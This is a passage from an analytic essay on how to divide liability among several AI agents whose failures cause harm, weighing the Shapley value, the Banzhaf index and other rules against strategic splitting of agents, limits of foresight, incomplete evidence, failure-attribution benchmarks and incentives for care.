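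Suppose instead that three firms each supplied one of the agents, and the agents' failures destroyed a customer's family photographs, a loss of 120. The customer would have to prove that a firm's product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the firm was careless. A checker that misses a fault could well count as defective, because courts must consider whether a product meant to prevent damage failed to do so.

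The customer could then claim the full amount from any firm liable for the same damage. A firm can't reduce its liability to the customer by pointing to a third party's conduct or a clause in a contract, although the customer's own fault may reduce it. The firm that pays may seek contributions from the others "in accordance with national law". The directive contains no formula for their shares, which could be 45, 45 and 30, equal, or any other division that national law allows.

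It does limit recourse in one case. If B's maker builds A's software into its own product, it can agree by contract not to claim against A's maker, provided that A's maker was a small enterprise or microenterprise when it put the software on the market. Under the Shapley value, B's maker would then pay A's 45 as well as its own 45, for a total of 90, and C's maker would still pay 30. C's maker would not have to cover part of A's share, as it might if A's maker were bankrupt, because B's maker has agreed in advance to cover all of it.

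If the liable firms are insolvent, or no firm can be held liable, the directive allows but does not require member states to compensate victims through a special scheme, preferably one that does not use public money.

For losses like the refund company's, claimants still depend on contracts and other national law. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive but later withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discuss the gaps this left, including the difficulty of assigning responsibility among the firms that build and supply an AI system. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that lawmakers were divided in October 2026 over whether to bring such rules back.

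## Splitting, merging and copying agents

Every allocation rule starts from a list of agents, and an operator can often change that list. The operator can run one job as three agents or report three agents as one system, and software is easy to copy. If the list affects the shares, an operator may be able to reduce its total share of responsibility without making harm less likely.

*Split-neutrality* would prevent this. It requires an operator's total share to stay the same when one of its agents is divided without changing what happens. Presenting several agents as one can't change their total share either.

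No rule satisfies split-neutrality, full allocation and symmetry together. Suppose operators P and Q each run one agent, and either agent could have stopped a harm of 100.

1. The agents are interchangeable, so full allocation and symmetry charge them 50 each.
2. P replaces its agent with two copies that make the same mistake. Any of the three agents could now have stopped the harm, so each pays 33.3.
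3. P's bill has risen from 50 to 66.7, although split-neutrality requires it to stay at 50.

### Splits that lower the bill

Suppose P instead divides its agent's job into two steps, each done by a sub-agent, and either Q alone or both sub-agents together could have stopped the harm. The Shapley value then assigns Q 66.7 and each sub-agent 16.7, the same shares as for the largest polluter and the two smaller ones in the salmon pond example. P's total share falls from 50 to 33.3.

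The table shows P's total bill under five rules.

| Rule | One agent | Two copies, either enough | Two steps, both needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 50 | 66.7 | 33.3 |
| But-for rule | 100 | 200 | 0 |
| Nucleolus | 50 | 66.7 | 0 |
| Average participation | 50 | 66.7 | 38.1 |
| Banzhaf index | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The nucleolus assigns P nothing in the last column because the only division in the core assigns Q the full 100, as in the salmon pond. *Merging and splitting in cooperative games* (Knudsen and Østerdal, 2005) proves more generally that any rule that ignores agents' names and chooses from the core whenever it can will let some agents gain by splitting and others by merging.

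In the refund case, splitting A in two has the same effect on the Shapley value as doubling A's weight. A's operator pays 65 instead of 45 if correcting either half would have stopped the loss, but only 25 if both needed correcting. An operator that chooses how many agents to list can therefore set its own weight, which is hard to accept when the weights are supposed to measure fault.

### Why the Banzhaf index is neutral for pairs

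The Banzhaf index gives every group of the other agents equal weight, so when it scores agent 1, agent 2 is present in half of the groups. Take any group S of outsiders, and write S1 for that group with agent 1 added. The contributions of agents 1 and 2 then average out to

½[v(S1) − v(S)] + ½[v(S12) − v(S2)] + ½[v(S2) − v(S)] + ½[v(S12) − v(S1)] = v(S12) − v(S).

The right-hand side is what a single merged agent would add to S. The terms for each agent on its own cancel, so it doesn't matter whether the two agents were copies or each did a necessary step.

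*An axiomatization of the Banzhaf value* (Lehrer 1988) used the effect of merging agents to characterise the Banzhaf value. *Amalgamating players, symmetry, and the Banzhaf value* (Casajus 2010) later showed that two axioms are enough: neutrality to merging any two agents, and the dummy axiom, which requires that an agent that adds the same amount to every group be assigned exactly that amount. Symmetry follows from these two, although earlier characterisations, including one by Casajus, had assumed it separately.

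Two agents can also cooperate without fully merging. *Collusion Properties of Values* (Haller, 1994) studies proxy agreements, in which one agent acts for both, and association agreements, in which either agent brings the other into any coalition it joins. Both kinds can reduce the pair's total under the Shapley value in some voting games, but neither ever changes it under the Banzhaf index.

Splitting in two leaves P's total share unchanged but changes Q's by half. When P runs two copies, Q's share falls from 50 to 25 and the shares add up to only 75. When P runs two necessary steps, Q's share rises from 50 to 75 and the shares add up to 125.

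P can also reduce its total share by splitting further. Three sub-agents bear 37.5 between them, four bear 25, and ten bear about 1, whether they are copies or necessary steps. Merging two of three sub-agents leaves that pair's total unchanged but changes the third's share, so neutrality for pairs doesn't extend to larger groups.

### Giving up symmetry instead

Dropping symmetry doesn't make full allocation possible if we keep the null-agent axiom. *Inclusive Collusion Neutrality on Networks* (Cho and Ju, 2016) gives a short proof for agents that share their resources, and it adapts easily to splitting. The adapted proof uses three agents and four possible harms of 100 each. For each pair of agents, one harm could have been avoided only if both had acted well, with the third agent a bystander. The fourth harm could have been avoided only if all three had acted well.

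1. Merge agents 1 and 2. Whether agent 3 originally needed agent 1, agent 2 or both, the new case is the same: the merged agent and agent 3 both had to act well. By split-neutrality, agents 1 and 2 together pay the same amount in all three cases.
2. When one of them is a bystander, the other pays that whole amount. Agent 3 therefore pays the same whichever partner it needed. Merging the other pairs shows that this is true of agents 1 and 2 as well.
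3. The shares in each pair add up to 100, so every agent must pay 50 when only one partner was needed.
4. By step 1, any two agents must then pay 50 between them for the harm that needed all three. That makes the total for all three only 75, which violates full allocation.

In Cho and Ju's model, agents stay on the list when they collude, which makes equal division look better than it is when agents can split. *Efficiency and Collusion Neutrality of Solutions for Cooperative TU-Games* (van den Brink, 2009) shows that, when the number of agents is fixed, equal division is the only rule that combines full allocation and symmetry with a similar kind of neutrality. Equal division fails too once splitting adds agents to the list.

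The conflict disappears if only neighbours in a network without loops can merge. Suppose the refund agents form a chain, A–B–C, with one end chosen as the root. Each agent's share is the harm that it and the agents farther from the root cause together, minus the harm those farther agents cause on their own. With C as the root, the shares of A, B and C are 0, 30 and 90. With A as the root, they are 120, 0 and 0. Merging neighbours never changes their total share, but both choices of root give the symmetric agents A and B different shares. van den Brink (2009), in *Comparable Axiomatizations of the Myerson Value, the Restricted Banzhaf Value, Hierarchical Outcomes*, defends the restriction by arguing that players who can't communicate shouldn't be able to collude. This argument is less convincing for software, because an operator can combine two of its agents even if they never exchanged a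 message.

### When merging pays

*Collusion, Exclusion, and Inclusion in Random-Order Bargaining* (Segal 2003) shows how merging two agents changes their total under rules such as the Shapley value. Merging raises the total if the other agents make the two less complementary, and lowers it if the others make them more complementary. In the refund case, A and B could each have avoided 120 alone, but only 120 together, so their contributions overlap by 120. If C had already acted well, A and B could each have avoided another 30 alone, but only 30 together, so the overlap would be 30. C's good conduct makes A and B less redundant, and therefore more complementary, so merging lowers their total.

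| Agents that merge | Their bill before | Their bill after | Change for the remaining agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 90 | 75 | C pays 45 instead of 30 |
| A and C | 75 | 60 | B pays 60 instead of 45 |
| B and C | 75 | 60 | A pays 60 instead of 45 |

A rule can block splitting if we accept that it will reward merging. Equal division is a crude example, because it charges an operator for each extra name. Knudsen and Østerdal's results imply that choosing the most equal division in the core also blocks splitting, provided that the agents are substitutes in avoiding harm both before and after the split. In the refund case, this rule charges each agent 40. If A and B merge, they pay 60 together instead of 80, so their operator saves 20 by reporting them as one agent.

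Agents may find it hard to work out which mergers would benefit them. *False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games* (2014) proves that in weighted voting, deciding whether a merger would help is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. This offers little protection against manipulation in a typical accident, because a computer can easily check all 1,023 groups that ten agents can form.

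*Coalitional Manipulations and Immunity of the Shapley Value* proves that, when the list of agents is fixed, a group can't gain under the Shapley value by reassigning its avoidable harm among its own members, as long as the group's total avoidable harm and everything outsiders add stay the same. The outsiders' shares then can't change, so neither can the group's combined share. The nucleolus lacks this protection. An operator with two agents on the list would gain nothing under the Shapley value by shifting blame between them in this way, but it might gain by reporting them as one agent.

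### Copying in data markets

Economists and computer scientists have studied copying most closely in markets for training data, where a seller receives a share instead of paying one. *A Marketplace for Data* (2018) gives an example in which two sellers offer identical data and the Shapley value gives each half of the payment. If one seller lists a second copy, that seller's share rises to two thirds, although the buyer gains nothing. The paper therefore requires *robustness to replication*, meaning that a seller can gain little or nothing by copying its own data.

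The arithmetic is the same as for P's two copies, but a data seller wants to make copies, while an operator facing a bill wants to avoid them. This could discourage P from running a second, independent checker, since P pays more if both fail.

*Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games* (Han, Wooldridge and colleagues, 2020) proves that when players are substitutes, a player who makes one copy of itself never lowers its total payoff under the Shapley value and never changes it under the Banzhaf index. With further copies, the Banzhaf total falls. This makes the Banzhaf index attractive in a data market, where a seller who copies excessively loses money. But it creates a loophole when dividing responsibility for harm, because four identical agents together receive half the share that one would.

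### Counting operators instead of agents

A rule can avoid these impossibility results if it uses information that isn't in the table, such as who runs each agent. The simplest way is to treat all of an operator's agents as one party. P's share is then 50 however many agents it runs, and the rule satisfies full allocation.

The Owen value, which Guillermo Owen introduced in 1977, also assigns a share to each agent. It needs groups fixed in advance, and it averages only over orders that keep each group's members together. If one firm runs A and B, four of the six orders remain. A and B pay 37.5 each and C pays 45, so the firm pays 75, the same as if A and B were one agent.

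The Owen value keeps symmetry between operators and between agents of the same operator, but not between agents of different operators. In the example with copies, it assigns 25 to each of P's two agents and 50 to Q's one agent, although any of the three could have stopped the harm. This division seems acceptable for a bill, since the operators pay, but it would mislead an engineer who wanted to compare the agents.

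C's owner has a stronger objection, because if A's operator buys B's operator, C's bill rises from 30 to 45 even though no agent has behaved differently. Grouping the agents by who operated them before the accident at least prevents the firms from merging afterwards to reduce their bill.

An operator might also divide itself into several companies and assign one agent to each. *Faithful Group Shapley Value* (Lee, Tang and colleagues, 2025) calls the equivalent trick in data valuation a "shell company attack" and proposes a value for groups of data that resists it. The method protects against regrouping a fixed set of data. A similar method for dividing responsibility for harm would fix the units, perhaps as individual safeguards, and add up the shares assigned to each owner's units. Regrouping would then leave the operator's total share unchanged, but somebody would have to decide whether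 a two-step check counts as one safeguard or two.

In 2005 Makoto Yokoo and colleagues proposed another approach for open online settings, the *anonymity-proof core*. It is based on participants' skills and is meant to withstand false names, collusion and hidden skills. An investigator who used skills instead of names would still have to find out which skills each operator had.

### Identifying the operator

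Any rule that counts operators needs a reliable record of which operator runs each agent. An agent identifier could provide one by linking each agent to the operator responsible for it. A unique name isn't enough, because two agents with different names may have the same operator.

In *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) tested how well different kinds of evidence can replace such a record. Their method groups data that appears to belong together and then computes shares for the groups. In simulations with eight data providers, they compared a manipulating provider's payment with what it would have received if it had been honest.

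| Evidence used for grouping | Data split among three names | Copied data under several names |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary Shapley value) | 1.60 times | 1.74 times |
| Similarity between examples | 1.61 times | 0.96 times |
| Recorded source of each example | 1.61 times | 0.96 times |
| True ownership | 1.00 times | 0.96 times |

Comparing data for similarity can expose copies, but it can't connect the parts of a divided dataset. Likewise, matching code or behaviour might reveal P's two copies but not its two-step job. For cases like this, Burnat and Davidson suggest evidence such as linked accounts, licence records and identity checks.

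Grouping unrelated parties can be worse than not grouping at all. When Burnat and Davidson made false matches common and divided each group's payment equally among its names, the manipulator's payment rose to 2.46 times the honest level. Grouping by similarity could be especially misleading for AI agents, because unrelated firms often build agents on the same model.

Charging a fee for each identifier would also limit splitting. Under the Shapley value, dividing P's job into two necessary steps saves P 16.7, and adding a third saves another 8.3. If each extra identifier cost 10, P would stop at two agents. But an operator that added a second checker to prevent harm would also pay the fee, and it already faces a larger bill if both checkers fail.

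## What agents could foresee and what an investigator can establish

An investigator who knows which operator ran each agent may still hesitate to hold an agent responsible for a harm it could not have foreseen. In the refund case, the Shapley value's shares of 45, 45 and 30 do not depend on how likely the loss looked beforehand. One proposal is to limit each agent's share by how well it could have foreseen the harm, but this can conflict with full allocation.

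### A theorem about feedback loops

In April 2026 Haileleol Tibebu and Hewan Shemtaga published a theorem about this conflict in *The Accountability Horizon*. Its four axioms must hold for every type of outcome. The foreseeability axiom caps an agent's share of responsibility at the probability it could have assigned to the outcome, given what it knew and chose to do. The causal axiom gives a share only to agents whose actions affected the chance of the outcome. The other two require that all responsibility be allocated and that at least one agent's share reach a fixed minimum.

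The theorem concerns feedback loops that include at least one person and one AI agent. For example, a diagnostic model informs a treatment model, the treatment model advises a doctor, and the doctor's corrections go back to the diagnostic model.

An AI agent's autonomy is the product of two numbers between 0 and 1. The first is how often the agent acts in ways its supervisor would not have approved, and the second is the share of the information in its beliefs that its supervisor lacks. An agent with values of 0.3 and 0.85 has an autonomy of about 0.26. Let *a* be the lowest autonomy of any AI agent in a loop with *n* members, including people. The proof has four steps.

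1. Some outcomes depend only on the members of the loop. By the causal axiom, nobody else can have a share in them.
2. To foresee such an outcome, each member has to predict what the others will do, including AI agents that are partly unpredictable. No member can therefore give the outcome a probability above 1 − *a*.
3. By the foreseeability axiom, each share is at most 1 − *a*, so the shares add up to at most *n*(1 − *a*).
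4. Full allocation requires a total of 1, which is impossible if *a* is greater than 1 − 1/*n*.

The proof never uses the axiom about a non-trivial share.

In one of the paper's examples, ten traders and compliance officers work with eight trading agents. The smallest loop has three members, so the threshold is 1 − 1/3, or 0.667. The lowest autonomy is 0.621, so the shares can total up to 3 × 0.379 = 1.137. If the lowest autonomy rose to 0.700, the shares could total at most 0.9, leaving at least a tenth of the responsibility unassigned. The threshold rises with loop length, from 0.5 for two members to 0.9 for ten.

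### Where the proof fails

Step 2 can't be right in general. Suppose we divide the trading system's results into "the loop loses money" and "the loop does not lose money". If only the loop's members can affect one of these, then only they can affect the other, so step 2 applies to both. With an autonomy of 0.700, no member could give either result a probability above 0.3, so each member's two probabilities would add up to at most 0.6. But they must add up to 1, because one of the two results must happen.

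The same contradiction arises whenever the autonomy is above 0.5, and the theorem's threshold is never lower than that. The mistake is to treat a limit on information as a limit on probability. A trader who doesn't know what the AI agents are doing, but knows that the system loses money on half of all days, can still put the chance of a loss at 0.5. An inequality in the paper's appendix includes a term for how often the outcome happens anyway, but the final formula omits it.

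Tibebu and Shemtaga also claim that some allocation satisfies all four axioms whenever the autonomy is below the threshold, or when no loop contains both people and AI agents. Their proof divides responsibility in proportion to foresight, which keeps every share within its limit only if the agents' foresight adds up to at least 1. They infer that it does from an added premise that the causes of an outcome must account for all of it. But a premise about causes doesn't establish how probable the outcome looked beforehand.

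The refund agents have no feedback loop, but they can still be a counterexample to the claim. Suppose A, B and C could each have estimated the chance of the loss at 10%. The foreseeability axiom then limits each agent's share to 12, which leaves 84 of the 120 unassigned.

If there are more types of outcome than agents, at least one type must cause this problem. Suppose the company distinguishes four types: no loss, a loss of 30, a loss of 120, and anything else. Each agent's probabilities for the four add up to 1, so the three agents' probabilities add up to 3. Full allocation for all four types would need a total of at least 4. An investigator could avoid the problem by merging some types, so whether it arises depends on how finely the investigator classifies outcomes.

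Tibebu and Shemtaga test their formulas on 3,000 randomly generated systems, each with five people and five AI agents. Some responsibility was left unassigned in every system above the threshold and in none below it. The tests could hardly have produced any other result, because they calculated the unassigned part with the formula 1 − *n*(1 − *a*). Tibebu and Shemtaga say that these experiments check only the model's internal consistency, and that testing it on real systems would require measuring the autonomy of deployed agents.

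The foreseeability axiom and full allocation still can't both hold if the agents' foresight of a harm adds up to less than 1. Accidents are usually unlikely, so this conflict arises in many of them, even when one person is driving alone. It therefore has little to do with autonomy or feedback.

### Foresight as a limit on a share

Shares of responsibility and probabilities both lie between 0 and 1, but they measure different things. Suppose a driver runs a red light, knowing there is a 1% chance of hitting someone, and kills a pedestrian. Under the foreseeability axiom, the driver bears at most 1% of the responsibility for the death. Most people would hold the driver fully responsible because they knowingly took the risk.

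*The Accountability Horizon* defends the axiom partly by appeal to proportional liability in tort law, under which a defendant pays according to the probability that its conduct caused the harm. But a court estimates that probability after the harm has happened, when only its cause is in doubt. We know that the refund loss would not have occurred without A's faulty order, so this doctrine gives no reason to reduce A's share, however unlikely the loss seemed beforehand.

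The paper also appeals to the moral principle that "ought implies can". The principle is a good reason for holding an agent responsible for nothing if it could not have known a harm was possible, but it doesn't justify holding an agent that knew of a 1% risk responsible for only 1% of the result.

If the limit determined how much a driver pays, it would also make risks very cheap. A 1% risk of a $1 million harm has an expected cost of $10,000, but a driver who pays 1% of the harm, and only if it happens, pays $100 on average.

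It seems better to account for foresight when setting the standard of good conduct. For example, if the company never gave B the purchase records that would have exposed the fault, B met the standard of due care and is assigned none of the loss. The Shapley value then assigns 75 to A and 45 to C, which still adds up to 120. If none of the agents could have known that anything was wrong, due care would not have reduced the loss, so there would be no avoidable harm to divide.

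This method is less suited to an agent that had only a faint warning, because it allows only two outcomes, that the agent met the standard or that it did not. A judge could reduce such an agent's weight instead.

### When the evidence is incomplete

An investigator may not be able to tell whether B had the purchase records. For such cases, Triantafyllou and colleagues propose an axiom called *Blackstone consistency*, which says that uncertainty must never raise an agent's share of responsibility above what it would be if the investigator knew all the facts. They named it after the English jurist William Blackstone, who thought it better to let ten guilty people escape than to make one innocent person suffer.

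To satisfy the axiom, the investigator lists every plausible account of the agents' conduct, works out the shares under each, and assigns each agent its lowest share.

| | A | B | C | Unassigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B had the records | 45 | 45 | 30 | 0 |
| B did not have the records | 75 | 0 | 45 | 0 |
| Lowest plausible share | 45 | 0 | 30 | 45 |

If B did have the records, A and C pay the right amounts and B avoids paying its share. If B did not have them, A pays 30 too little and C pays 15 too little. Nobody pays too much, as long as the true account is on the list.

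No rule can satisfy both Blackstone consistency and full allocation unless the evidence is good enough to settle the shares. If no share may exceed its true value and the shares must add up to the harm, every share must equal its true value. Here the evidence allows A's true share to be either 45 or 75, and the share a rule assigns can't equal both.

Triantafyllou and colleagues also consider a weaker safeguard, which applies the rule to the plausible account in which the agents performed best. The total responsibility assigned never exceeds the actual harm, but one agent can still be assigned too much. The refund company lost 120 under both accounts, so the investigator may use either under this method. Choosing the wrong one would assign B 45 too much, or A 30 too much and C 15 too much.

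These methods were tested in simulation, with a margin of error in each agent's estimated chance of choosing each action. One test used the pilot and supervisor on the grid. The other used the two-level graph, with the rule changed so that the four agents scored only when two of them were on each level. Applying the Shapley value to a single best estimate usually blamed some agent too much, and the excess grew with the margin of error. Taking the lowest plausible shares never blamed any agent too much, but the total blame assigned shrank as the margin grew.

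The amount of blame that disappeared depended on the rule. The but-for rule and max-efficient rationality assigned no blame even at fairly small margins. Average participation stayed closest to the shares it would have assigned with full information. The Shapley value deviated more from its full-information shares but assigned more blame in total. Triantafyllou and colleagues observe that rules that assign more blame tend to be less robust to uncertainty. Robustness alone is a poor reason to choose a rule, because a rule that never assigns blame is perfectly robust.

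Part of the loss comes from a shortcut. An agent's lowest share is difficult to calculate exactly, so the shortcut uses a safe estimate that can be lower than the true value. Suppose an agent could have raised the team's score to between 8 and 10, and the actual score was between 5 and 9. The shortcut subtracts the highest actual score, 9, from the lowest achievable one, 8, so it assigns the agent no responsibility. But the two figures may come from different accounts, and the agent may have lowered the team's score by at least 1 point under every account.

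When the estimated shares are close to the true ones, the rule's other axioms still hold approximately. For example, if the errors in all the shares add up to at most 5, the estimated shares of two interchangeable agents differ by at most 5, and an agent whose true share is zero is assigned at most 5. The monotonicity axioms compare two cases, so the possible error doubles to 10.

Triantafyllou and colleagues acknowledge that assigning agents too little responsibility can encourage bad behaviour. Under Blackstone consistency, an operator would also benefit from keeping vague logs, since each additional plausible account of events can only lower its agents' shares of responsibility. A court could instead interpret gaps in the evidence against the operator that had a duty to keep the records, but that operator's agents would then lose the axiom's protection.

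### The number of counterfactual runs

Even with complete records of what happened, an investigator has to work out what would have happened if each group of agents had behaved well. With *n* agents there are 2ⁿ groups, including the empty one. Unless someone can calculate these outcomes directly, each group needs its own counterfactual run.

If each run takes a minute, ten agents need 1,024 runs, or about 17 hours, and twenty agents need more than a million, or about two years. Language models may respond differently each time, so the result for each group may have to be an average of several runs. The Banzhaf index and average participation also use all the groups, whereas the but-for rule needs only one run for each agent, plus the record of what actually happened.

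Calculating shares of responsibility takes longer when the agents' conduct is uncertain. In the graph simulation, with only four agents, calculating the Shapley value took about 2 seconds when their conduct was known. Calculating the lowest plausible shares took about 92 seconds, because the program had to search for the worst and best plausible conduct for each group separately.

When there are too many agents to test every order of correction, the investigator can average over a random sample of orders, as Tang and colleagues did in their simulations. With twenty agents, 1,000 orders need at most 20,000 runs, which would take about two weeks at a minute each. The runs are independent, so the investigator can split them among several computers.

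The error shrinks with the square root of the number of orders sampled, so halving it takes four times as many orders. In the refund case, A removes 120, 30 or nothing depending on the order. An estimate of A's share from 100 random orders would typically be off by about 5, and one from 10,000 orders by about 0.5.

Sampling preserves some of the axioms exactly. The contributions in each order add up to the whole harm, so the estimated shares do too, and an agent that adds nothing to any group still gets a share of exactly zero. Symmetry, however, holds only approximately. A and B might get 47 and 43 after a small number of orders, and B's owner would have reason to ask for more orders to be sampled.

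### Runs that don't match the original

A counterfactual run is useful only if it differs from the original solely because of the change under study. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, tested whether unchanged saved copies of a system would behave like the original. They used a scripted agent instead of a language model, and tools that failed at random.

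Researchers restored 24 saved states. The restored run differed from the original in 9 of the 24 when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when they failed 20% of the time. The saved states left out the current position in the sequence of random numbers that determined when a tool would fail. Once the researchers saved and restored that position too, all 24 runs matched the originals.

An investigator could easily miss this problem, because five copies of the same saved state always matched each other, even when they all differed from the original. The differences also never changed the scripted agent's final score, and Pakhomov and Nijkamp did not measure whether they would affect a language model's behaviour. Such differences could still distort a division of blame. If A's corrected run avoids the loss only because a payment tool happened to fail in that run, the calculation wrongly counts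 A as able to prevent the harm.

To find out what would have happened if A had written the order correctly, the investigator also has to restore the company's system to its state just before A wrote it. By the time C acted, the faulty order was already in the database. If the investigator only edited the conversation to show C a correct order, the database would still contain the faulty one, and that combination could never have occurred.

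### Finding the responsible agent in the logs

Reading the logs takes much less work than running counterfactuals, and researchers have tried to automate it. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first benchmark for this, Who&When, built from 184 failures in 127 systems of language-model agents. Another language model, called the *judge*, reads the log and names the responsible agent and the step where it made the decisive mistake.

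The best method for finding the agent was right 53.5% of the time, and the best for finding the step was right 14.2% of the time. Random guessing found the agent in 29% of logs from automatically generated teams and 12% of logs from a human-designed team. In the longest logs, which had 93 to 130 steps, every method's accuracy at finding the step was close to zero.

By late 2026, newer methods scored far higher on some tests. Duan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RecordRoute*, trained a program to rank the steps in a log by their words and fragments of words. It found the exact step in 90.9% of cases on Who&When Pro, a larger benchmark. *ReCast* (2026) describes how that benchmark's creators produced its failures artificially, by inserting an error into a successful run and keeping the result only if the run then failed. On natural failures from another benchmark, TraceElephant, the same method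 found the exact step in only 27.1% of cases, compared with 18.8% and 11.0% for two rival methods.

Inserted errors may be easy to find for reasons unrelated to what caused the failure. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, trained a simple word classifier that classified each step separately, so it could not compare a claim with earlier steps. It found 95% to 100% of the inserted errors in the two Who&When Pro systems that record the agents' reasoning. In one of these systems, the recorded reasoning stopped at the inserted error. Judges trained on that system's logs scored almost 100%, but their accuracy fell by 31 to 99 percentage points when Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning to the later steps.

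On the AFTraj benchmark, the word classifier was right on 65.7% of inserted errors, and GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, on 48.1%. The ranking reversed on natural failures, where GPT-4.1 was right 54.5% of the time and the classifier 20.0%. A company that chose its method by accuracy on inserted errors would therefore have picked the worse one for diagnosing its own accidents.

| Benchmark | What the method has to find | Method | Accuracy |
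|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | Agent | Best 2025 method | 53.5% |
| Who&When | Step | Best 2025 method | 14.2% |
| Who&When Pro (inserted errors) | Step | RecordRoute | 90.9% |
| TraceElephant (natural failures) | Step | RecordRoute | 27.1% |
| AFTraj (natural failures only) | Step | GPT-4.1 | 54.5% |
| Aegis | Exact set of faulty agents | GPT-4.1 | 20.7% |

The rows aren't directly comparable because the logs differ in length and difficulty. Progress looks smaller on the original benchmark. *DeFA* (2026) used three different models to rerun a 2025 method in which the judge reads the log step by step. The method identified the correct agent in 41% to 47% of cases and the correct step in 22% to 27%. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that every method it compared was much better at identifying the agent than the step. The strongest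 models of late 2026 might do better than those in the table.

People find the task hard too. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the logs for Who&When, and each was unsure about 15% to 30% of their answers. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) reports how well the experts who labelled TraceElephant agreed before they discussed their answers. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.72 on the agent and 0.64 on the step.

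The Who&When benchmark defines the responsible agent as the one that made the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success, so even a method with a perfect score would not divide responsibility among agents. In the refund case, the responsible agent is A, although correcting B's mistake would also have prevented the loss. Used as an allocation rule, this definition would charge A all 120 and B nothing, which violates symmetry.

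Aegis tests whether a model can name every faulty agent in a conversation, which is closer to what an allocation rule needs. Xu and Gao found that GPT-4.1 named exactly the right set in 20.7% of cases. On a score that gives credit for partly correct answers, it did no better than a method that accused every agent. Such mistakes change the shares. If a judge missed B's failure in the refund case, the Shapley value would move B's 45 to A and C.

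Errors in single cases matter less when a diagnosis draws on many failures. In the human-designed team, every method that Zhang and colleagues tested correctly identified the agent responsible for the most failures. An engineer could use that result to decide which agent to fix. But a firm billed for one accident could reasonably insist that the investigator confirm the judge's answer with a counterfactual run.

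Sometimes no agent is responsible for a failure. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined logs from Magentic-One, a team of agents in which an orchestrator directs the others. In 25 runs, the model provider's content filter had blocked a request from the orchestrator, and the script running the experiment then printed a final answer that no agent had written. The existing labels attributed 4 of these failures to the orchestrator and the other 21 to other agents, usually the one that browsed the web.

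## What each allocation rule leads agents to do

Agents, or the people who train and run them, can change their conduct to reduce their shares of a harm once they know how an investigator will divide it. Suppose each agent tries to minimise its own cost, which is what it spends on care plus its share of any harm. A *Nash equilibrium* is a combination of choices in which no agent could lower its own cost by changing only its own choice. An equilibrium is efficient, in the economic sense, if no other combination of choices has a smaller total of harm and spending on care.

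### Dividing the total without knowing who did what

Suppose two agents can each take a precaution that costs 30 and prevents 50 of harm. Both precautions are worth taking. But if each agent pays half of whatever harm occurs, a precaution saves the agent that takes it only 25, so neither agent takes one. Each then pays 50 for a total harm of 100, when the precautions would have cost them 30 each.

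An unequal division doesn't help. For both agents to take care, each one's share must rise by at least 30 when the harm rises from 0 to 50. If the investigator can't tell which agent was careless, both shares have to rise together, by at least 60 in total, but full allocation lets them rise by only 50.

In 1982 the economist Bengt Holmström proved that if the shares of a team's agents depend only on the total output and always add up to it, the efficient levels of effort are never a Nash equilibrium. *Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004) lists the conditions: there are at least two agents, each can vary its effort continuously, more effort always raises output but without increasing returns, and the efficient plan requires some effort from everyone.

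Border's proof carries over to harm. At the efficient level of care, the last bit costs exactly as much as the harm it prevents. An agent that lets the harm rise by a small amount ε saves about ε in care, so its share must rise by at least that much to deter it. Because nobody can tell which of the *n* agents took less care, every agent's share must rise, by about *n*ε in total, while the harm has risen by only ε. Equal division would have worked if the precaution above had cost 20 instead of 30, but when care is continuous, some precautions are always barely worth their cost, and the rule fails on those.

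One way to get both agents to take care is to give up full allocation. If each agent pays for the whole harm, a precaution saves its owner 50, so both agents take it. But the company then collects 100 whenever one of them slips and causes 50 of harm. Border describes a scheme that pays the agents a bonus only if output reaches the efficient level. For harm, the equivalent is a fixed fine, say 35 each, whenever the harm is above the efficient level. Nobody pays if both agents are careful. But if one is careless, the other pays the fine whatever it does and has no reason to take care, so carelessness by both is also an equilibrium. If the agents dislike risk enough, a rule can keep full allocation and still get both to take care by making one agent, picked at random, pay heavily whenever the total is too high, but that seems hard to defend as a judgment of responsibility.

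Holmström's problem arises when care has a cost of its own, so the fixed percentages in *Efficient liability assignment under shock propagation* are not a counterexample. Each firm's payment depends only on the total loss, the payments add up to that loss, and firms still choose the cheapest path. Choosing well costs them nothing, so any positive percentage of the loss is reason enough. The same is true of any group of firms, because its combined payment is also a fixed percentage.

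The theorem doesn't apply to most of the rules in earlier sections because they use more information than the total harm. To fill in a table of avoidable harm, an investigator has to find out what each agent did. If one agent skipped the precaution and the other took it, the Shapley value assigns all 50 to the careless agent and nothing to the careful one. Only the careless agent's share has to rise, so the shares can still add up to the total.

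### The two fires again

*Causation and the Incentives of Multiple Injurers* (Lando and Schweizer, 2021) compares several rules for injurers who choose their care at the same time. Each injurer has a fixed standard of due care, set to minimize the total cost of harm and care, and pays nothing if it meets that standard.

To test the rules on the two campers, Rosaria and Vincenzo, suppose the lodge is worth 100 and putting out a campfire properly costs 10. The table shows Rosaria's total cost, including the cost of care.

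| Rule | Rosaria's choice | Cost if Vincenzo is careful | Cost if Vincenzo is careless |
|---|---|---|---|
| But-for rule | Careful | 10 | 10 |
| But-for rule | Careless | 100 | 0 |
| Shapley value | Careful | 10 | 10 |
| Shapley value | Careless | 100 | 50 |

Under the but-for rule, it is an equilibrium for both campers to take care. Steven Shavell showed in 1980 that such an equilibrium always exists under this rule, and most economists who studied the question saw no need for courts to go beyond it. But it is also an equilibrium for both campers to be careless, because either fire would have done the damage alone, so neither camper is liable. Under the Shapley value, taking care saves Rosaria 90 if Vincenzo is careful and 40 if he isn't, so she takes care whatever she expects him to do.

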